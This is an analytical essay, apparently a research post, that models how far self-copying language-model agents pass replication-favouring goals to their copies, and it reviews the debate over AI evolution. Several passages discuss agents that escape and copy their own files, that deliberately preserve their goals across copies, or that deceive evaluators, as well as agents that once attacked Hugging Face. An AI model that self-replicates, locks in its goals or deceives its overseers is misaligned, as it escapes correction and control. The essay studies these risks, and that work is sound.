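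Personality scores don't always affect behaviour as expected. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) assigned them to agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash and correlated them with five measures of behaviour. The agents' tendencies partly resembled those of human participants. But neurotic people in the human study had switched strategy often, while neurotic agents switched slightly less than other agents and moved away from their neighbours.

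In *TerraLingua*, the prompt that all agents shared seems to have greatly affected how long populations lasted. When it encouraged agents to be creative, they neglected food and reproduction, and populations lasted 108 steps on average, barely longer than one agent's lifetime. With the standard prompt, populations lasted about 1,670 steps.

The notes let agents acquire ideas from agents other than their parents. A separate AI model reconstructed which notes had influenced which. The longest chains of influence averaged 175 links in the standard runs, and still averaged 51 when agents could write notes but couldn't see existing ones. Messages and the agents' own memories may account for some of the links in that condition. Others may be errors, where the model behind the agents wrote similar notes independently and the reconstruction counted them as linked.

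The same doubt applies to stated goals. One agent said, "I am reproducing to continue my legacy." It may have said this because of its fertility score, or because it had read something similar in a note. But any agent with the same weights might have said it when told that its time was running out. The agents that Masumori and Ikegami studied reproduced without any inherited scores.

### Other simulations with built-in heredity

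Several other simulations settle the question of inheritance in advance. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) has a "heritability coefficient", h, which the researchers set to 0.9. Before a random mutation, an offspring's capability is

h × (stronger parent's capability) + (1 – h) × (parents' average)

Parents with capabilities of 100 and 120 would have an offspring with a capability of 119. The coefficient h is neither of the geneticist's measures of heritability. If h were zero, every offspring would get its parents' average, and the slope of offspring capability on that average would be 1. A higher h moves offspring towards the stronger parent, which raises the population's average even if all pairs have equally many offspring. The inherited trait is also a capability rather than a goal.

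In *Evolutionary ecology of words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025), each agent carries a word, such as the name of an animal. When two agents meet, a language model determines which word wins, and the loser takes on the winner's word, which may later mutate. Words spread and diversify this way, but the agents don't have offspring.

In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents live as prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and the prompt for one type says that its "only goal is to survive and reproduce". The software tracks lineages and examines how behaviour persists and changes across generations. Persistence alone would not show that a parent had passed the goal on, because the researchers wrote it into the prompt for that type.

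### Has anyone measured the heritability of a goal?

No published experiment is known to have measured the parent-offspring slope of an operative goal in language-model agents, although the measurement is feasible. *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes a simulation of artificial agents in which every offspring receives hereditary material from two parents. The researchers crossed the parents in a balanced set of combinations and observed five behaviours in the newborn agents before any learning. Each parent's identity explained part of the differences in all five. When the researchers replaced one parent's hereditary material and kept the rest the same, the behaviours changed more than when they redrew only the random mutations. The resemblance was therefore inherited, but the traits were simple behaviours and the result applies only to that simulation.

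Nobody has shown a heritable goal in a deployed population of agents either, whether or not the goal favours replication. The chatbot personas that users carry from chat to chat are the closest candidates, but nobody has recorded which persona came from which and compared their goals.

This lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because so few people have looked for it. It has also left the scientific dispute largely theoretical. In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Maarten Boudry countered that such systems are "domesticated, not feral", and the three researchers replied that the threat was too grave to leave to intuition. Pilgrim and colleagues offered their market as a first piece of empirical evidence.

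Some kinds of reproduction are probably not happening unnoticed. According to Hintze, current large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect. Training a child model is also slow, taking about two days on a specialised processor for two billion tokens. The smallest model that wrote a working genome in Hintze's tests was 45 times larger than the one that served as a parent. These obstacles don't apply to agents that copy only their text files.

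The first estimates could come from existing data. Pilgrim and colleagues have published every prompt and transcript from their market, along with the records of descent, so anyone could plot each agent's accuracy against its parent's. The random-replacement runs would suit this best, because selection didn't decide which agents became parents. The *TerraLingua* dataset is also public, and anyone could use it to check whether agents with high fertility scores had more offspring and whether those offspring reproduced more than others.

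## What does selection do when goals are only partly inherited?

Comparing enough copies with their parents could show that a replication-favouring goal has a transmission fidelity of 0.5, but not whether the goal would take over. In the example where agents with the goal left three copies and the rest left one, the average score rose by 0.15q in one round of copying. Over fifty rounds, the outcome also depends on how often circumstances produce the goal in copies that didn't inherit it.

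### From one round to many

For simplicity, suppose each agent either has the goal or lacks it, and let p be the share of agents that have it when they start running. Agents with the goal leave three copies each and the others leave one, so every 100 agents leave 100(1 + 2p) copies. Of these, 300p have a parent with the goal, which is a share of 3p/(1 + 2p).

A copy takes after its parent with probability q. It then has the goal if its parent had it and lacks the goal if its parent lacked it. Otherwise its circumstances decide, and they produce the goal with probability r. The share of holders in the next generation is

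p′ = q · 3p/(1 + 2p) + (1 – q)r

If half the agents hold the goal at the start, and q and r are both 0.5, the share rises to 62.5% after one round, 66.7% after two and 67.9% after three. It levels off at 68.3%. Selection adds less each round because fewer agents without the goal remain, while the copies that take nothing from their parents pull the share back towards 50%.

The share settles where the equation returns the same p. Setting p′ = p and multiplying by 1 + 2p gives

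2p² + [1 – 3q – 2(1 – q)r]p – (1 – q)r = 0

When r is 0.5, the positive solution is

p = [q + √(q² – q + 1)] / 2

When r is 0, circumstances never produce the goal, and the equation becomes p(2p + 1 – 3q) = 0. Its solutions are p = 0 and p = (3q – 1)/2.

| Transmission fidelity (q) | Final share if r = 0.5 | Final share if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Goal lost |
| 1/3 | 61% | Goal lost, slowly |
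| 0.5 | 68% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If every agent left the same number of copies, the share would settle at r for any q below 1, so the goal would die out if r were 0. With r = 0.5, selection doesn't change the share when q is 0, but raises it by 18 percentage points when q is 0.5 and by 43 when q is 0.9.

A goal's prevalence alone doesn't show whether copies inherit it. A population in which 93% of agents have the goal could have q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, or q = 0 and r = 0.93, in which case no agent inherits it. If an operator made all agents leave equally many copies, the goal's share would fall towards 50% in the first population, covering half the distance in about seven rounds, and stay at 93% in the second. If the operator instead removed the circumstances that induce the goal, its share would fall only to 85% in the first population, but the second would lose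 the goal in one round.

### The fidelity threshold

With r = 0, the goal survives only if q is above one-third. A holder leaves three copies, of which 3q have the goal on average, and an agent without the goal leaves one copy without it. While the goal is rare, it therefore spreads if 3q is greater than 1. At q = 0.3, each holder leaves an average of 0.9 holders, so the goal declines even though holders leave three times as many copies as other agents.

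More generally, if holders leave W copies for every one that the others leave, the goal survives when

qW > 1

and its share settles at (qW – 1)/(W – 1). A goal that brings ten times as many copies can survive a fidelity of just over 0.1. One that brings 10% more copies needs a fidelity above 0.91. Slight advantages therefore matter only when inheritance is nearly perfect, and a researcher who found that some goal helped agents to multiply a little would still need to know q before predicting that it would spread.

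The number of copies multiplied by the fidelity also determines which goal spreads faster. Suppose agents with one goal get three copies each per round with a fidelity of 0.5, and agents with another goal get two with a fidelity of 0.9. The first group multiplies by 1.5 per round and the second by 1.8, so the second goal wins despite producing fewer copies. Biologists call a similar idea the survival of the flattest. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, illustrates it with two peaks in a fitness landscape. Most offspring of organisms on a tall, narrow peak fall off it through mutation, while most offspring of those on a lower, broader peak stay on it, so the lower peak can end up with more descendants. Harris notes that experiments on evolving viruses have confirmed this prediction.

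A small amount of re-induction makes the threshold less sharp. If q is 0.3 and r is 0.01, the goal settles at about 4% instead of disappearing, which is four times the share that circumstances would sustain without selection.

### What the model leaves out

The equation tracks averages in a very large population, and a new goal usually starts with one agent. If that agent and every later holder leave exactly three copies and q is 0.5, the goal is above the threshold, yet luck alone will end it about 24% of the time. (The chance x that a holder's line dies out satisfies x = [(1 + x)/2]³, because each of the three copies must either lack the goal or found a line that dies out too.)

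The model replaces each generation with the next, but software parents can keep running after they reproduce. If parents keep their original goals and continue copying alongside their offspring, the population approaches the same final shares, but more slowly.

The fixed ratio of three copies to one is harder to defend. Agents that multiply use up computing budgets and attract attention, so their advantage may shrink or reverse as they become common. The model also gives every goal the same q, and it keeps r constant, which excludes parents that recreate their own circumstances for their copies.

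Goals that spread between agents of the same generation change the result most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took up their aim from what others had posted on a shared board. Suppose that a copy that inherits nothing from its parent adopts the goal of a randomly chosen agent instead. Then r equals p, and

p′ – p = q[3p/(1 + 2p) – p]

The bracket is positive whenever some agents have the goal and others lack it, so the goal spreads through the whole population at any q above zero. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when AI systems share traits across lineages. Sharing does slow selection in this version, because a low q makes every step smaller, but it also removes the threshold. A goal passed on with a fidelity of 0.1 would die out under strict descent, but here its share grows by a fifth each round while it is rare.

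### When the models differ too

The agents so far have had identical weights. Now suppose half of them run on model A and half on model B, copying preserves the weights exactly, and no goal passes from parent to copy in any other way (q = 0). Agents running on model A form the replication-favouring goal in 20% of their contexts, and those running on model B form it in 40%.

Agents on model A leave 1.4 copies on average, and agents on model B leave 1.8. Model B's share rises from 50% to 56% after one round, 92% after ten and 99% after twenty. The share of agents with the goal rises from 30% to nearly 40%, then levels off. From then on, almost every agent has the same weights, and any difference in goals comes from context.

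Heritability was low throughout. At the start, weights explained 0.01 of a total variance of 0.21, or about 5%. The parent-offspring slope was also about 5%, because weights were the only relevant thing that parent and copy shared. Selection still replaced one model with the other, because even a weak effect on copying accumulates when the weights behind it are copied without error. By the end heritability was zero, so a measurement taken only then would show no inherited differences, even though selection had already changed the population.

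The general rule is that, without mutation, mean fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this rule in 1930, and Harris derives it from the Price equation. If we count only differences between the models, the mean here is 1.6 copies and the variance is 0.04, so the mean should rise by 0.025, which it does. The rise ends when only the fittest type present at the start is left.

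New models could start the process again. *Instrumental succession*, which looks at the transfer of agency from people to AI, discusses a related process called the Baldwin effect. When a learned behaviour helps animals reproduce, selection favours genes that help them learn it faster or more reliably, until it is close to an instinct. The paper compares this loosely with the way pre-training builds human habits into a model. A closer parallel would be a series of model variants, each slightly more likely than the last to form a replication-favouring goal. Selection among them could push r towards 1, and almost every agent would then have such a goal without any parent having passed it on through its text.

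Models may also differ in how firmly a copy holds on to its parent's goal. For example, one model might form the goal afresh in 80% of cases but never transmit it, while another forms it in only 20% of cases but has a q of 0.9. Lineages on the first model grow by a factor of 2.6 per round. On the second, the share of holders settles at 88%, and the lineage grows by a factor of about 2.76. Selection would eventually favour the second model because its copies seldom lose the goal, even though they rarely form it afresh. A safety test that ran each model from a clean start would instead rank the first as more likely to have the goal.

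### Do copied agents meet the inheritance condition?

Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems satisfy Lewontin's conditions. As Boudry and Friederich summarise the argument, there are many AI systems, they will differ in fitness, and people will retain and copy some of their features more than others. But copying features is not enough to satisfy the third condition in the 1970 wording that Boudry and Friederich quote from Lewontin. That wording requires a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to later generations.

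With identical weights, random circumstances and q = 0, the copies of an agent that left three copies will leave no more, on average, than the copies of an agent that left one. With models A and B, or with any q above zero, the number of copies an agent leaves is correlated with the number its copies leave. Hendrycks's premise therefore holds for weights, but it is unproven for goals, and his conclusion that selection will make AI systems selfish is about goals.

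Hintze seems to contradict Hendrycks by classing the exact copying of a weight file as replication that cannot lead to evolution. This is true of a single lineage if only its weight file is considered. But a population of several models can still change by selection until one has displaced the rest, and a lineage with fixed weights can change through the text its agents pass on. Hendrycks and Hintze disagree only if they mean the same thing by "AI system".

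Hintze's list of ways to reproduce includes one that combines the two kinds of inheritance. The offspring gets an exact copy of the weights and a collection of training text that can mutate. Fine-tuning on that text then changes the weights. Hintze did not test this mode, although it is the closest to what developers already do with agents' records.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned about evolvable AI in PNAS in April 2026. They expect such systems to evolve faster than organisms because they will inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The claim depends on how people or agents make the copies, since a copy that receives only the original weights inherits no acquired traits. Even when copies do inherit acquired traits, the losses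 in summaries and handovers suggest that q falls well short of 1.

Change through acquired traits also needs no selection. It may be just as dangerous, but limiting how many copies the most successful agents make would not slow it.

The abstract of their article, reprinted by The Living Library, proposes controls on replication and asks that people "treat model variants as genetic material". Rules for model variants would cover inheritance through weights, but they would not cover an agent that copies only its text files and leaves the weights on a company's servers, because this creates no new variant. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, come closer to covering this case. They want regulators to assess how evolvable a deployment is by examining the whole agentic system around the model, using measurable thresholds. The product qW would be a natural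 measure, although it would have to be estimated separately for each goal and each way of copying.

### Does it matter who does the selecting?

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks starts from this broad definition and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced meek and obedient animals, because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated for the same reason, and would call them feral if the systems began to reproduce without human control. They add that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, since people also breed dogs to fight.

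In the model, control over reproduction changes W (the number of copies that holders of a goal leave for each copy that non-holders leave) but not q or r. If a developer dislikes a goal and copies agents without it three times as often as agents with it, the results for r = 0.5 mirror those in the table.

| Transmission fidelity (q) | Final share when holders leave three times as many copies | Final share when holders leave one-third as many |
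|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 7% |

Selection can domesticate AI agents or make them feral only if copies inherit their goals at least partly. If copies form their goals afresh, breeding from the obedient agents won't make later copies more obedient, and both the reassuring comparison with dogs and the alarming comparison with wolves fail.

Developers also have a tool that breeders lacked until recently. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer version of his 2026 PNAS commentary, Boudry points out that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. Retraining changes the reaction norm of every copy made from the new weights, so it can lower r whether or not goals pass from parent to copy. Boudry presents this as domestication, though much of it is closer to redesign.

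Boudry also says that a Darwinian account of deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Deceptiveness would have to be heritable and improve fitness in the environment where selection takes place. He thinks neither the published behaviour of language models nor current techniques come close to meeting these conditions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them and tests the result. Boudry replies that people wrote the benchmarks that determine which agents have offspring. He is right that people do the selecting, but the example also involves inheritance, because each new agent starts from its parent's code.

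Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under full human control. They argue that as AI systems become more complex, testers will have to judge them by their behaviour and will miss rare catastrophic failures. Separating weights from context makes this objection more precise, because testers observe a model in only some contexts, while copying its weights reproduces its responses to all of them. If a model behaves dangerously in one context in 10,000, a thousand randomly chosen tests will miss the behaviour about nine times in ten. A million exact copies, each in its own context, would show it about a hundred times.

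Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders didn't understand the genetics behind the traits they selected either. But puppies in a litter normally have different genes, so a hidden defect affects only some of them, while a defect in copied weights is in every copy. This uniformity also has an advantage, since a developer who finds the defect can correct it once for all future copies.

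Boudry also contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every context, with the narrow, context-dependent goals of programmed systems. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. In the terms used for water fleas and weights, the evolved drives have flat reaction norms and the programmed goals have steep ones. Language models have goals of both kinds. An assigned profit goal gave way easily under pressure, while GPT-5 mini defended privacy even against its instructions. Selection can still act on a goal with a steep reaction norm if copies inherit the context.

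Drexler's description fits how models are trained inside a company but would not fit agents that copied their own text files, because whole systems, including their accounts and memories, would then succeed or fail together.

Both sides neglect what an escaped AI agent would inherit from its training. A reader's comment under *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* makes this point by comparison with feral dogs, which are more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that humans shaped. An escaped agent would also be feral rather than wild, since humans shaped it too. If it kept its weights, it would keep the responses that training gave it, and exact copying would preserve them better than sex and mutation preserve the temperament of dogs. They would lose this protection if the agent were fine-tuned after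 escaping or switched to another model.

Once the two kinds of inheritance are distinguished, the remaining dispute is mostly about likely outcomes and how much risk to accept. Müller and colleagues believe that self-replication in current systems, though not itself a product of evolution, makes uncontrolled evolution possible, and that the possible collapse of society justifies acting on the worst case. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and objects that precaution can also do harm, such as the deaths that followed from avoiding nuclear power. Both sides support banning the release of self-replicating agents. No measurement of heritability would settle how much risk to accept, but measuring q would show whether one necessary condition for the evolutionary scenario is met.

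### What a theory of self-designing AIs assumes

Harris's April 2026 paper considers AI systems that design their successors. A successor may have little in common with the system that designed it. People decide how much computing power each system receives for its descendants, and this allocation is the system's fitness. The chance that program m produces program n as its successor is a fixed number, Q_nm, which doesn't depend on what other systems are doing, how people react, or which designs are already common. The model also excludes merging two systems' code and reusing part of an earlier system, so every program has a single parent.

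Harris calls a trait heritable if every possible successor of a program with the trait also has it. Running on model B meets this all-or-nothing standard if copies always keep their weights. A goal with a q of 0.9 fails it, even though the parent-offspring slope would be 0.9 and selection could spread the goal to most of the population. Harris does allow systems without a trait to produce successors that have it, and he treats this inflow as immigration. Re-induction of a goal in copies of agents that lack it is immigration in this sense.

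Without further assumptions, fitness need not rise in this model. It can even fall towards zero, for example if each program designs a successor worse than itself. Harris adds a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever produces further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges on the highest value that any lineage can reach, and locked copies take over the population.

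The locked copies permanently preserve whatever has worked. They also build in the assumption that an identical copy has identical fitness, which needs testing for language-model agents. Locking an agent in Harris's sense would require fixing its instructions, memories and the relevant features of its circumstances, as well as its weights.

Harris's main warning is that if people reward both real capability and success in deceiving them, and the two contributions to fitness are additive, then under η-locking both rise to their maximum. Boudry asked whether deceptiveness would be heritable and would improve fitness. Harris's model assumes both. Harris suggests allocating computing according to automated tests. Systems may still learn to game these tests, but the tests wouldn't specifically reward deceiving a human judge. He leaves open how much of the theory holds under partial inheritance.

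### Agents that preserve their goals on purpose

So far, q has depended on what happens to be in the files and how the next model reads them. An agent that plans ahead has a reason to raise q, because a backup copy is useful to it only if the copy continues the same work.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, deliberate record-keeping raised the share of restrictions that survived a summary from 17% to more than 90%. If goals behaved like those restrictions, the text always reached the copy, and copies acted on it 80% of the time, fidelity would rise from about 0.14 to at least 0.72, crossing the threshold of one-third. Tasks usually survive summaries better than restrictions do, so the fidelity of a real goal might start higher than 0.14.

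Shutting down copies that lack the goal doesn't increase the number that have it. If each copy has a 0.3 chance of inheriting the goal (q = 0.3), an agent that makes three copies has 0.9 holders on average, with or without the check. Holders still decline relative to agents that leave one copy each. To end up with three holders, the agent would have to make ten copies on average, so its success would depend on how much computing power it had.

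Agents may also differ in how much they care about preservation. An agent with a long-term aim has something to protect, whereas one that is only answering the next question does not. Let the goal's holders pass it on with a fidelity of 0.9, let the others' lack of it pass on with a fidelity of 0.5, and let r be 0.5. In each round 5% of the holders' copies lose the goal, and 25% of the others' copies gain it. The share of holders settles where losses equal gains, at

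0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) = 83%

This happens even if all agents leave the same number of copies. A goal that leads its holders to guard it can therefore become common without favouring replication, so common goals are not necessarily the ones that produce the most copies.

A lineage that fixed its goal, its text and its weights would be safe from drift but unable to adapt when its circumstances changed. Hintze explains that selection generally lowers mutation rates because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and that this happens even where a higher rate would help in the long term. In organisms, chance and the resources that accurate copying takes keep the rate above zero. In software it can reach zero, as it did in the populations that switched off their own mutation. Hintze asks whether a model capable of choosing would prefer perfect copies or imperfect reproduction and the chance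 to adapt. An agent could try to lock its goal and let its methods vary, provided the two can be separated. In the fund simulation, a history of purchases was enough to make several models depart from their stated goal, so changes in method may also change the goal.

Boudry and Friederich expect advanced AI systems to plan their own development and see no reason to think this would involve less foresight than breeding does. They ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection. Each system might choose what its successors want, but if many systems do so independently, the ones whose choices lead to more copies will still make up more of the next generation, whatever each of them intended. Foresight replaces selection only where a single planner controls all the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want centralised and complete human control over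 AI reproduction.
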